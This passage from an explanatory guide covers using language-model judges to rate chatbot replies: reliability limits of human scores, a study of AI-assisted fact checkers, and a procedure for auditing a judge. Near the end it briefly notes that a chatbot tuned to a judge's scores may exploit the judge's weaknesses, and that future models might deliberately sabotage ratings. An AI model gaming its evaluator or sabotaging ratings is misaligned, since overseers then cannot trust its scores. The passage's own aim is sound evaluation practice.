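A perfect judge has a correlation of 1 with real quality, so the highest correlation any judge can be expected to have with human ratings is the square root of those ratings' reliability. The table assumes that a single human rating has a reliability of 0.30, as in the study of film conversations.

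| People per response | Reliability of their mean | Perfect judge | Judge with a true correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

A judge whose scores correlate at 0.60 with the mean of three people's scores may therefore be a good one. Unreliable human scores may also partly explain the modest correlations in the item response study.

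The formula also helps interpret the voice-agent result, because kappa behaves roughly like a correlation when both answers are about equally common. If two people agree with a kappa of 0.43, one person's verdicts have a correlation of √0.43, or 0.66, with the opinion that people share. The main judge's kappa of 0.51 implies a correlation of 0.51 / 0.66, or 0.78, so it tracked the shared opinion better than a typical annotator did.

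But the opinion that raters share can be wrong. Suppose that real accuracy contributes a variance of 0.2 to human scores, and that a confident tone, unrelated to accuracy, contributes 0.1 because it impresses everyone. Individual errors add 0.7 for one person, or 0.233 for the mean of three, so the mean of three has a total variance of 0.533. A judge that measures only accuracy has a correlation of √(0.2 / 0.533), or 0.61, with that mean. A judge that also responds to tone exactly as people do reaches √(0.3 / 0.533), or 0.75, so a researcher who chose the judge with the higher correlation would choose the one whose scores are distorted by tone.

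Agreement between two judges doesn't solve this problem, since they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. The planted-error test described earlier is better evidence because the researcher knows which replies are false. A judge can rate all 160 of the test's replies in one go, including the versions with confident and cautious wording.

### AI help for human fact checkers

Some crowd workers secretly consult chatbots, but a model can also assist raters openly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this open assistance with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. They used as their standard the labels of careful human raters, who had already marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

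The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, quoting evidence, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Prolific workers checked the same sentences without the AI's help. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the workers' majority vote.

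| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with workers deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to the workers. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these and the workers' majority vote on 71.3 percent, so handing them over produced about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should.

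They then tested which kinds of help improve workers' accuracy on these 280 sentences, giving each kind to a different group. The table shows the main kinds.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
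| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers who saw the AI's verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning relied on the verdict too much. They did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The quoted evidence was the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Workers who saw it didn't have to search for evidence but still had to draw their own conclusions. For a hotel chatbot, the equivalent would be to highlight the sentence about parking without saying whether the reply agrees with it.

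The benefit may not last. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided individuals were 82.7 percent accurate on the full set, up from 75.1 percent. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again.

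### What to leave to people

The case for replacing crowd workers with language models is strong for accuracy ratings. The AI in this study beat the majority of the workers on a harder task than comparing a reply with one hotel entry. A model also doesn't tire, and it can reread a long document for every reply. With a model, a developer can test far more questions on the same budget.

Critics can point out that a judge repeats its mistakes. Different workers' habits partly cancel out, but a judge that accepts confidently stated errors will accept them in every reply, and rating more replies won't help. If a developer keeps choosing the version with the highest score, the chatbot may also come to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues add that future models might deliberately sabotage ratings, and that people are by definition right about human preferences.

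That last argument applies to appropriateness, because whether a reply sounds natural to a traveller depends on who is asking, unlike whether it contradicts the hotel's entry. A sensible division is therefore:

| Rating | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against a short document | The model, with people taking uncertain cases and a random sample |
| Accuracy against a long document | The same, with the relevant passages highlighted for people |
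| Appropriateness during development | The model, to catch obvious faults such as asking a settled question again |
| Appropriateness in published results | People |
| Tone, or which of two good replies travellers prefer | People |

### Auditing the judge

Suppose a judge has to rate 2,000 replies for accuracy. The researcher could proceed in these steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the definitions, and run the planted-error test.
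2. Have the judge score each reply ten times, with enough randomness for the runs to differ, and send every reply on which fewer than seven runs agree to people. If this is 15 percent, as in Jain and colleagues' study, people get 300 replies.
3. Draw 200 of the other 1,700 replies at random and have three people rate each without seeing the judge's score.
4. Where the people and the judge disagree, have an expert compare the reply with the document. The expert should also check some replies on which they agree, because both may have missed the same error.

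People then rate 500 replies instead of 2,000, which cuts the crowd's wages from $1,500 to $375. If the judge was wrong about 6 of the 200 sampled replies, its error rate on the 1,700 is about 3 percent, but it could be from 1.4 to 6.4 percent, or between 23 and 109 replies. A sample of 200 is too small if a wrong answer could injure someone.

When a study compares chatbots, people need to score a separate random sample of replies from each one, because the judge model may favour one chatbot, especially one built on the same model as the judge. The average difference between the human and judge scores in each sample gives the correction for that chatbot. Suppose the judge gives chatbot A a mean of 4.60 and chatbot B 4.50. If people score A's sampled replies an average of 0.15 lower than the judge does, and B's 0.02 higher, the corrected means are 4.45 and 4.52, which puts B ahead. Errors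 in the human scores carry over into the corrected means, and the researcher has to estimate the corrections again whenever the judge, its prompt or either chatbot changes.
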